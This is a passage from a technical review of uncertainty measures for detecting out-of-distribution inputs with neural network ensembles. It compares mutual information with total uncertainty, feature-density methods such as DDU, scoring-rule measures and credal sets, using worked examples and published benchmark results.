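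The OOD image has higher MI than the ambiguous image but lower total uncertainty, because the networks' average entropy on it is so low that their disagreement doesn't make up the difference.

MI leads on ImageNet-O, but its AUROC there is only 0.624, so it misranks more than a third of the pairs of one ID and one OOD image. Some of these errors come from the dataset, because about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images contain an object from an ImageNet class. If those images score like ID images on both measures, MI's lead on the remaining images is about a quarter larger than the table shows.

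A selection like the one used to build ImageNet-O could also arise in practice. If a system first rejects inputs on which one network has low confidence, the remaining OOD inputs are those on which that network is confident. An ensemble that then checks the accepted inputs would face a problem much like ImageNet-O, and MI could be the better score for that second check.

Xia and Bouganis point to a similar case in machine translation, where models sometimes copy unfamiliar text with high confidence instead of translating it. In 2021, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales found that measures of disagreement could detect this.

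Training can also remove the conditions that favour MI. In outlier exposure, developers train the network to give every class the same probability on example OOD inputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, this turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty and makes entropy a more reliable score. Each member learns to be uncertain about such inputs, so the members' predictions are less likely to differ. Outlier exposure helps only if the training examples resemble the OOD inputs the network later receives.

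MI sometimes detects better even when neither condition clearly applies. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained ensembles of three other network designs on CIFAR-100, with SVHN and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. MI had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, although mostly by less than 0.015. The largest gap was with ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, where MI reached 0.816 and total uncertainty 0.777. Total uncertainty also scored below a single network's entropy (0.798), which is unusual for an ensemble. With VGG-16, however, total uncertainty had the higher AUROC in both CIFAR-100 comparisons, by 0.076 on SVHN and 0.024 on Tiny ImageNet. Network design therefore matters too, and ambiguity and confident disagreement don't fully predict which score will detect better.

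### Why one member can't replace the ensemble

When MI works well, replacing the ensemble with one of its members can reverse the ranking of some inputs. This follows from the result by Mukhoti and colleagues about inputs with similar total uncertainty but different MI. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, its exact conditions are:

- Their total uncertainties differ by at most ε.
- The MI of x₁ is higher than that of x₂ by more than δ.

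Average member entropy is total uncertainty minus MI, so it must be lower for x₁ than for x₂ by more than δ − ε. The entropy of at least one member must then be lower by more than δ − ε too. If δ ≥ ε, that member is less uncertain about x₁ than about x₂.

For example, if an OOD input and an ambiguous ID input both have a total uncertainty of 0.70 nats, but their MIs are 0.40 and 0.10, then their average member entropies are 0.30 and 0.60. At least one member's entropy must therefore be at least 0.30 nats lower for the OOD input. A user who kept only that member would rank the OOD input as the more familiar of the two, and can't tell in advance which members would produce this wrong ranking.

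In this example, the two inputs have equal total uncertainty, and only MI ranks them correctly. The proposition doesn't establish how often this happens. It assumes that the OOD input has the higher MI, but x₁ could equally be an ID input, and MI would then rank the pair wrongly. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether MI adds useful information to total uncertainty.

The proposition is also a reason to be careful with evidence from single networks. Low entropy in one network doesn't rule out high MI in an ensemble, because the other members may be just as confident about a different class. An ensemble may therefore catch some of the failures that Li and colleagues found with single networks.

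### When every member makes the same confident mistake

Neither score can detect an OOD input if all members confidently assign it to the same class. MI can't exceed total uncertainty, so when total uncertainty is near zero, MI is too. Suppose five networks that distinguish cars from trucks all give a picture of a dog a 0.99 probability of being a truck. The picture's total uncertainty is 0.056 nats and its MI is zero. A clear photograph of a truck could produce the same probabilities, so no score computed from them could separate the two images.

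The ensemble members may agree because they were trained on the same data and all rely on a feature that the dog shares with trucks. In that case, adding more members of the same kind doesn't help.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found such failures with medical records. They trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features from the first 48 hours of each stay. To imitate corrupted data, they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They repeated this with 100 different features and tried several scores, including entropy and MI.

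A good detector should detect more extreme values more easily. For most of the networks, the AUROC instead fell as the values became more extreme, whichever score the researchers used. It fell to well below 0.5, which means the corrupted records usually got lower uncertainty scores than the real ones. The theorem by Hein and colleagues about very large inputs helps to explain this. It doesn't imply that different networks will choose the same class, but MI would have risen if they had often disagreed.

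Anchored ensembles were an exception. Their training pulls each member's weights towards different random values, which may keep the members from all reaching the same solution. The ensembles' AUROC did not fall in the same way, but their predictions of mortality were slightly worse. This suggests that confident agreement depends partly on how the members are trained.

Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of the training data, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and used them as OOD inputs. The models could detect only the newborns. Even models that estimate how common an input is, without relying on a classifier's confidence, failed on the other groups. Those patients may have been too similar to the rest, so this result is weaker evidence of confident agreement than the test with corrupted values.

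Later work found similar confidence in larger networks. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on the "striped" images from Textures, and the classifiers' uncertainty scores were no better than random guessing at detecting them. They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of ID examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both OOD datasets.

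Some of this confidence may be justified. Many of the striped images show zebras, so a network that confidently answers "zebra" is right about those. SNLI poses the same task as BART's training data with different sentences, so BART may answer correctly there too. QNLI is a clearer failure because it poses a different task, which BART's three answers don't fit.

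## How data, model size and similar members shrink the epistemic score

Mutual information (MI) is low whenever ensemble members agree. More training data, larger networks and members built from the same model all make agreement more common, which lowers MI. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a lower MI harms OOD detection only if it changes which inputs score higher.

### Why more data lowers epistemic uncertainty

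Each training example makes some settings of a network's weights less plausible. As examples accumulate, the posterior distribution over the weights narrows, and models drawn from it make increasingly similar predictions. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, note that epistemic uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N training examples if the model is identifiable, meaning that different weights always give different predictions. That rate is not guaranteed for large networks, but in experiments on images and text their uncertainty still followed predictable trends on both ID and OOD inputs. Even large datasets usually left a meaningful amount of epistemic uncertainty.

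In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal found that their networks' epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on images from a different dataset, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. They concluded that data can remove epistemic uncertainty, except on OOD inputs. Later work on classifiers contradicts the aleatoric result, since average member entropy often rises on OOD images too.

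*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures epistemic error against known label probabilities instead of by disagreement between networks. With up to 45,000 low-resolution ImageNet images, the aleatoric part stayed near 0.10 nats, while the epistemic part generally fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. Epistemic uncertainty temporarily rose, however, between about 2,000 and 10,000 images. The paper attributes the low values before that rise to overfitting, which made the networks overconfident.

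### What the Laplace experiment measured

Li and colleagues argue that this decline makes epistemic uncertainty unsuitable for OOD detection. With unlimited ID data, the posterior would collapse and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist.

In a 2025 experiment, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

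The score in their figure is maximum softmax probability, the confidence of the averaged prediction. Like total uncertainty, it reflects both ambiguity and disagreement. When the posterior is wide, the sampled models disagree about some unfamiliar inputs, which lowers confidence on them. This effect disappears as the posterior narrows, so the experiment shows that a score similar to total uncertainty loses its epistemic part. It doesn't show whether MI alone would have ranked the inputs any worse.

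### A score can shrink without changing the order

A regression with one unknown weight shows why the size of an epistemic score and its ability to detect are separate matters. Suppose y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and all n training inputs are at x = 1 or x = −1. The least-squares estimate of w then has variance σ²/n. Multiplying the estimate by x gives the prediction, so:

epistemic variance at x = σ²x²/n

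As n grows, the epistemic variances of an ID input at x = 1 and an OOD input at x = 5 both approach zero, but the OOD input's variance remains 25 times the ID input's, so their order doesn't change.

Total variance also includes the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, total variance keeps the correct order too. But a network usually predicts a separate noise variance for each input, and its prediction for an unfamiliar input may be badly wrong. Suppose σ² = 1 at the training inputs, but the model wrongly predicts a noise variance of only 0.5 at x = 5.

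| Training examples | Epistemic, x = 1 | Epistemic, x = 5 | Total, x = 1 | Total, x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 2.500 | 1.100 | 3.000 |
| 48 | 0.021 | 0.521 | 1.021 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.750 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 1.0001 | 0.5025 |

The OOD and ID inputs have equal total variance at 48 examples. With more data, total variance depends mostly on the noise estimates and is lower for the OOD input. If the model had predicted extra noise at x = 5, much as average member entropy often rises on OOD images, total variance would have ranked the inputs correctly for every n.

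A linear regression with many weights behaves similarly. For large n, the epistemic variance is about (σ²/n) · xᵀS⁻¹x, where S is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. The factor σ²/n is the same for every input. The factor xᵀS⁻¹x measures how far the input extends in directions the training data barely covers, and it approaches a fixed value as n grows.

*Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports a comparable result in a neural network. The network's epistemic uncertainty varied across a structure under load. Training on fewer samples raised the overall level but left the general spatial pattern the same. This shows that the size of an epistemic score can change much more than its pattern, although the experiment did not test OOD detection.

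### When more data does harm detection

More data can make MI a worse detector if the errors in estimating MI don't shrink as MI does. In the regression with σ² = 1, the gap between the epistemic variances at x = 5 and x = 1 is 24/n. If incomplete training adds random errors of about 0.01 to each estimate, those errors are as large as the gap at n = 2,400, and as n grows further they increasingly determine which of the two points scores higher. A small ensemble also causes errors, but these tend to shrink in proportion to the disagreement between its members.

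The order also becomes uninformative if the model no longer distinguishes the inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified the three trained classes with about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Any last-layer ensemble built on those features would have the same problem, because it gives identical predictions for inputs with identical features. Training on more pictures of the same three classes would not necessarily fix this.

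Classifiers have a further problem that the regression lacks. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and an ensemble has two members with different values of w. With little data, the weights might be −1 and 5. With much more data, they might be 1.9 and 2.1. In nats, the scores are:

| Weights | MI, x = 1 | MI, x = 5 | Total, x = 1 | Total, x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
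| −1 and 5 | 0.347 | 0.673 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000006 | 0.366 | 0.0006 |

With little data, the members confidently predict opposite classes at x = 5, so both scores rank the OOD input higher. With more data, both members are almost certain of the same class. Their weights still differ, but this hardly affects the probabilities because the curve is nearly flat there, and both scores now wrongly rank the OOD input lower.

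This example supports Li and colleagues' conclusion more than the regression does. With extra ID data, members that confidently disagreed can come to confidently agree, but total uncertainty then fails along with MI, so this is not a reason to prefer the total score.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that MI in real networks could tend to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. They used ensembles of ten networks and MC dropout, and varied the amount of training data and the width of simple networks with two hidden layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC of MI fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected SVHN well.

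The small networks had low MI on CIFAR-10, as expected after training on many images, but their MI on SVHN was even lower. Confident agreement, as in the two-class example, could explain this, but Fellaji and Pennerath did not identify the cause. Their results on MNIST were better, with higher average MI on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST for every combination of network width and training set size.

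Ensemble members trained on very little data can disagree less than members trained on more. In a separate test with ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, MI on ID images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell. Below that size, MI barely distinguished the images the ensemble misclassified from those it got right. A low MI can therefore mean that the networks have learned too little for their disagreement to be informative.

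### Larger networks and ensembles of ensembles

Fellaji and Pennerath found that wider networks had lower MI on MNIST for the same amount of data. This is surprising because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, so they might be expected to disagree more. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) proposes an explanation that starts from an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

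Suppose two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and two others predict (0.01, 0.99). As a four-member ensemble, they have an MI of 0.637 nats. If we instead pair each network with one that predicts the opposite class and treat each pair's average as one member, both members predict (0.5, 0.5), so their MI is zero. Total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, because the average of all four networks has not changed.

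The disagreement still exists within the pairs. For groups of any size, the MI of all the networks equals the MI between groups plus the average MI within them. As each group gets larger, its average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The groups then make nearly identical predictions, and the MI between them approaches zero.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first as 24 separate members and then combined into fewer, larger groups, down to two groups of twelve. MI on SVHN fell sharply, but MI's AUROC declined slowly. Kirsch considers this modest decline large enough to cancel a leading method's advantage over a simple baseline.

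The regrouping also reduced the number of members being compared from 24 to two. MI estimated from two groups is noisier, which may explain part of the lower AUROC. Another of Kirsch's experiments, on a small regression task, avoids this problem by always comparing ten groups. Epistemic uncertainty still fell steadily as each group grew from one network to 64. Averaging 64 independent networks divides the variance between groups by 64 on average at every input, so this reduction alone would not change the ranking of the inputs.

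Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves somewhat like an ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. To test whether disagreement falls with width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST as OOD data. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many.

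| Width | Mean MI, ID | Mean MI, OOD | AUROC of MI | AUROC of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

MI fell by about half on the OOD images and by about three quarters on the ID images. The ratio of the OOD mean to the ID mean therefore doubled, from 5.7 to 11.5, and the AUROC of MI on this task improved even though MI itself shrank. Total uncertainty still had a slightly higher AUROC at every width, but its lead fell from 0.009 to 0.003.

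Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement from a single wide network. The method selects ten subsets of the network's weights, chosen to classify the training digits well while overlapping as little as possible. The resulting sub-networks did disagree, with a mean MI of 0.086 on Fashion-MNIST. But their MI had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.848 for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the original width. Their total uncertainty, at 0.838, was also slightly worse than the original network's entropy, at 0.843. Kirsch considers the experiment consistent with the hypothesis that internal averaging causes the collapse, but not proof of it.

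### The ceiling on disagreement

The number of members limits MI, no matter how unfamiliar the input is. The proof uses the fact that MI is the average of KL(pₘ‖q) over the M members, where q is their average prediction.

1. The average q(k) includes the term pₘ(k)/M, and its other terms can't be negative. Therefore q(k) ≥ pₘ(k)/M.
2. Rearranging gives pₘ(k)/q(k) ≤ M, so the logarithm of this ratio is at most ln M.
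3. KL(pₘ‖q) is an average of these logarithms, weighted by pₘ(k), so it is also at most ln M.
4. MI is the average of these KL divergences, so MI ≤ ln M.

MI reaches the limit only if no two members give any probability to the same class. For five members the limit is 1.61 nats.

*Position* derives a related bound on total uncertainty. For each class, the average prediction is at most the highest probability that any member gives, and at least that probability divided by M. Taking logarithms and averaging over q gives:

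B ≤ H(q) ≤ B + ln M, where B = −Σₖ q(k) ln maxₘ pₘ(k)

For two members that predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), B is 0.010 nats and the upper limit is 0.703, so the total of 0.693 is near the top of the range. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando infer that the epistemic signal may saturate, with different degrees of distribution shift producing similar values. This is one reason they conclude that disagreement can't reliably separate ID from OOD inputs.

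The bound is correct, but it doesn't establish that conclusion about detection. If every OOD input reached the ceiling and every ID input stayed below it, MI would have an AUROC of 1. Saturation would make it harder to distinguish mildly unfamiliar inputs from extremely unfamiliar ones, but it would lower the AUROC only if many ID inputs also came close to the ceiling.

In published experiments, average MI is usually far below the limit. Kirsch's narrowest networks had a mean MI of 0.228 nats on OOD images, about a tenth of the 2.30 nats possible with ten members. MI on OOD inputs is therefore more often low because members agree, or are unsure in similar ways, than because the ensemble has too few members to allow a higher value.

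### Members built from one pretrained model

Ensemble members can also disagree less because they share most of their weights. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* builds all its members from one pretrained model to avoid the cost of storing several large networks. The method, SVE, splits each weight matrix W into three factors:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions in the layer's output and input spaces, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which determine how strongly each direction contributes. SVE keeps U and V fixed and gives every member its own singular values, biases and final classification layer. Small random changes to the starting values make the members differ, and training increases the differences. The members can reweight the pretrained model's directions in U and V but can't learn new ones there.

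The paper compares four SVE members with a deep ensemble of four networks, using CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as out-of-distribution data. The results come from a single run.

| Method | Score | Mean, ID | Mean, OOD | OOD-to-ID ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Total | 0.451 | 1.247 | 2.8 | 0.819 |
| SVE | Total | 0.578 | 1.728 | 3.0 | 0.839 |
| Deep ensemble | MI | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 | 0.825 |
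| SVE | MI | 0.007 | 0.026 | 3.4 | 0.827 |

SVE's mean MI on OOD images was less than a tenth of the deep ensemble's, yet the AUROC of MI was almost the same. The paper emphasises SVE's higher OOD-to-ID ratio and interprets it as disagreement concentrated where it is useful. But the ratio is a poor guide to detection, because a few very high scores can raise the OOD mean without improving the ranking of most OOD-ID pairs. Within SVE, for example, MI has a higher ratio than total uncertainty but a lower AUROC.

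These figures only partly support the paper's statement that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection. MI led by 0.006 with the deep ensemble, but total uncertainty led by 0.012 with SVE. Total uncertainty also had a slightly lower FPR@95 with both methods. One run can't show whether such small differences would hold up in repeated runs.

A separate test on flower photographs shows how much MI depends on design choices. When all SVE members started with identical singular values, MI was zero. Randomly changing these values by 0.1% to 1% raised MI to about 0.04 and improved accuracy from 90.8% to almost 95%. Changes of 10% raised MI to 0.106, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. The training images were the same throughout, so the higher MI came from how the members were initialised, not from a lack of data.

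## Other measures of epistemic uncertainty

Mutual information (MI) requires several predictions per input, and its value depends heavily on how researchers produce them. Other epistemic scores either need only one network or compare an ensemble's predictions differently. Researchers have published OOD results for four families of these scores.

| Family | What goes in | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
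| Feature density | one network's internal features | few training images have similar features |
| Loss-based measures | the predictions of several members | knowing the right member would avoid a lot of loss |
| Credal sets | a range of plausible probabilities for each class | the ranges are wide |
| Dirichlet outputs | one network's evidence for each class | there is little evidence for any class |

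### Density of a network's features

Before a classifier computes its logits, it turns each image into a vector of numbers called features. If a new image's features are far from those of the training images, the image is probably unfamiliar. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures this with one network:

1. Train a classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalisation, both explained below.
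2. Run the training images through it once. For each class c, compute the mean μ꜀ and covariance matrix Σ꜀ of the features, which define one Gaussian per class.
3. For a new image with features z, add up the Gaussian densities, weighting each by the class's share π꜀ of the training data: density(z) = Σ꜀ π꜀ N(z; μ꜀, Σ꜀).
4. Use −ln density(z) as the epistemic score.

DDU needs no OOD images. It uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities as a separate aleatoric score, which a user should trust only if the density is high. The same Gaussians could also produce class probabilities, but DDU uses the softmax layer for classification because, as Mukhoti and colleagues prove, the best mixture for estimating density is not always the best one for predicting classes.

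The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. For example, Li and colleagues showed images of dogs to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, and the dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats.

Step 1 is meant to prevent this. A residual block adds a correction g(z) to its input z, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If g multiplies distances by at most c, two inputs at a distance d leave the block between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, they keep at least half their distance. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. It also applies to distances measured in pixel values, which are a poor guide to differences in meaning, so only experiments can show whether the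 density detects new classes.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with ensembles of five networks on CIFAR and ensembles of three on ImageNet. The last column gives the AUROC of total uncertainty or MI, whichever was higher.

| ID data | OOD data | Network | DDU | Better ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
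| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.731 | 0.648 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 0.543 | 0.606 |

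A single network with DDU matched or beat an ensemble in most comparisons. The exception on ImageNet-O was VGG-16, whose features may well have collapsed because it has no residual connections. Giving each class its own covariance matrix worked better than sharing one matrix, except when SVHN was the OOD set.

On CIFAR, the paper takes its single-network entropy from a separate network without spectral normalisation, so these experiments don't compare DDU's density with a total score from the same network. The paper makes that comparison only on its ambiguous digits, where density clearly beat entropy for one network design.

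Distance-based scores can also confuse ambiguous images with out-of-distribution ones. DUQ, an earlier single-network method, measures how close an image's features are to the centre of the nearest class. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous image falls between two centres, so DUQ can assign it as much uncertainty as an image that is far from all of them.

### Why DDU came last on corrupted ImageNet

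In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, using mildly corrupted photographs as the OOD data. DDU had the lowest AUROC, 0.675, while a closely related method based on the Mahalanobis distance had the highest.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a class mean, relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction:

d²(z) = min꜀ (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)

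Here, Σ is a single covariance matrix for all classes. Suppose a class has its mean at zero, with a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16. The second point is much more unusual because training images rarely vary that much in the second feature.

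The method in the benchmark computes this distance in several layers of the network. It also changes each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which makes ID and OOD images easier to tell apart. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each layer from a validation set of ID and OOD images.

That last step explains why the Mahalanobis method came first, since the OOD images in the validation set had corruptions of severity two, like those in the test. DDU had no OOD images to learn from. The Mahalanobis method fell behind deep and shallow ensembles at severity three, and did worse than an ordinary network at severities four and five.

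DDU also did worse than an ordinary network, which tuning doesn't explain. The choice of OOD images is probably part of the reason. DDU's good result on ImageNet came from ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because they make a network confident, which puts entropy at a disadvantage. Corruption usually makes a network less confident, which helps entropy. A classifier also learns to give a slightly blurred dog similar features to a sharp one, since the label is the same. DDU uses only the features just before the logits, which may retain little trace of the blur. The Mahalanobis method can also use earlier layers, which respond more to noise and texture.

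Corruption can't be the whole explanation, however. DDU beat the other single-network methods in Mukhoti and colleagues' 2023 tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the 2024 benchmark, it ranked near the middle on corrupted CIFAR-10, ahead of an ordinary network. Something about ImageNet or how the researchers trained on it must have contributed.

The reversal may be partly due to Mucsányi and colleagues fine-tuning an existing ResNet-50 for 50 epochs, since some of its features may have collapsed before spectral normalisation could prevent it. The number of parameters may also have contributed. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries, which DDU must estimate from at most 1,300 images. The 2023 experiments on ImageNet had the same difficulty, though, so it can't explain the reversal alone.

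The benchmark also favoured methods that produce several predictions per image, because each could use the best of many scores, while DDU had only its density. Mucsányi and colleagues did not test a total uncertainty score for DDU. They note that adding its density and entropy terms would work poorly because the density term is usually much larger.

DDU can also lose its speed advantage on ImageNet. In the 2023 paper, labelling every pixel of a street or household photograph took 264 milliseconds with DDU and 876 with an ensemble of three networks. In the 2024 benchmark, processing a batch of ImageNet images took 2.4 seconds with DDU and 0.5 seconds with a deep ensemble. Evaluating 1,000 large Gaussians for every image probably accounts for most of DDU's extra time.

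### Measures from other loss functions

MI belongs to a family of scores that differ only in their loss function. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, define these scores by assuming that one ensemble member, chosen at random, gives the true probabilities. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting with the ensemble's average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting with the correct member. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is the expected loss avoided by knowing which member is correct.

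Three common losses give the following scores, where pₘ denotes member m's probabilities, q their average, and k* the class with the highest probability under q.

| Loss | Total | Epistemic, averaged over members |
|---|---|---|
| Log | H(q) | KL(pₘ‖q), which gives MI |
| Squared | 1 − Σₖ q(k)² | Σₖ (pₘ(k) − q(k))² |
| Zero-one | 1 − maxₖ q(k) | maxₖ pₘ(k) − pₘ(k*) |

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, regardless of confidence. If every member favours the same class, their average favours it too, so that class is k*. Each member's highest probability is then pₘ(k*), so the epistemic score is zero. Learning which member is right would not change the predicted class, so it would not prevent any mistakes.

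Two hypothetical ensembles show the difference. In the first, both members favour the first class but disagree about how likely it is. In the second, the members favour different classes.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | MI | Squared | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.100 |

Zero scores limit the AUROC. If all members favour the same class on 40% of OOD images, those images score zero and can at best tie with ID images. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even if every ID image also scores zero.

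Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. An ensemble of five networks had the following AUROCs.

| OOD data | MI | Squared | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

MI also had the highest AUROC with MC dropout and the Laplace approximation on all three OOD sets. Its lead over the squared-loss score was at most 0.013, so the choice between them hardly matters on CIFAR-10.

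The choice of measure matters much more on ImageNet. With a pre-trained network and MC dropout, MI had an AUROC of 0.969 on SVHN, compared with only 0.580 for the squared-loss score and 0.857 for the zero-one score. On ImageNet-O, the AUROCs were 0.711 for MI, 0.688 for the squared-loss score and 0.550 for the zero-one score.

The number of classes may explain why squared loss did so badly on SVHN. Suppose two members each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. They disagree completely, and their MI is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But every probability differs from the average by only 0.005, so the squared-loss score is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. That is a ninth of the score for the first pair in the example above, whose members predict the same class. Squared loss measures absolute differences between probabilities, which are small when a network spreads its prediction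 over many classes, while KL divergence depends on ratios and can still be large.

The 2024 benchmark provides further evidence for MI over squared loss. Mucsányi and colleagues included the variance of the class probabilities, averaged over the classes. This is the squared-loss score divided by the number of classes, so it ranks images identically. For the two methods with every score plotted, MC dropout and a network with a Gaussian-process layer, MI detected corrupted ImageNet images better than this variance at all five levels of corruption. The variance of the logits did worst of all the scores that a user could compute.

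The 2025 experiments used only epistemic scores for OOD detection, although each loss also provides a total score from the same predictions. For zero-one loss, the total score is one minus the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the experiments also left out the field's oldest baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues compared total entropy with mutual information and found that total entropy was better at every severity with the Gaussian-process layer, and at every severity except the mildest with MC dropout.

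The finding that MI is best therefore applies only to comparisons among epistemic scores. Hofman and colleagues caution in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that an AUROC reflects the kind of shift in the OOD images researchers choose, as well as the quality of the score. The best loss also depends on the task. In active learning, the zero-one score required the fewest labels, perhaps because a new label is most useful when the members favour different classes.

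### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are plausible for one input under the model. Unlike MI, it doesn't require the assumption that the members are equally likely to be right, because it records only which predictions are plausible.

A user can build one from an ensemble. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives become the ends of an interval. The credal set then contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within these intervals and add up to one. A common epistemic score is the gap between the largest and smallest entropy in the set:

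entropy difference = max H(p) − min H(p), over all p in the set

Suppose three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Over the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy ranges from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so the entropy difference is 0.368. MI is only 0.087 because it averages over all three members, two of which agree. Adding more members at 0.5 would lower MI further but leave the entropy difference unchanged.

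A serious weakness of the entropy difference is that it doesn't always increase when the members disagree more. If the probability of the first class lies between 0.05 and 0.5, the score is 0.495 nats. Widening the interval to between 0.05 and 0.95 leaves the score unchanged because it adds no new entropy values, even though the members could then confidently contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues also tested two measures that don't use entropy. The generalised Hartley measure adds up the probability that the credal set leaves undecided within each group of classes, giving larger groups more weight. With two classes, it equals the width of the interval. The Wasserstein measure adds up the members' distances from the central prediction that is closest to them overall, and doesn't use a credal set.

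Their 2026 comparison covered six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and ensembles that share weights and need less computation. They computed all the scores from the same predictions. The table gives average AUROCs. For the ship classifier, the new images came from other collections of ship photographs.

| ID data | OOD data | MI | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
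| Ships | New ship images | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.886 |
| Ships | Corrupted images | 0.825 | 0.851 | 0.793 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.780 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.880 |

The Hartley measure had the highest average on all four pairs, and beat MI by 0.065 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The entropy difference also uses credal sets but was the worst score on both ship tests, so the Hartley measure's lead doesn't show that credal sets are better in general. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither way of representing uncertainty is better on its own, and that the result depends on which measure a user computes from it.

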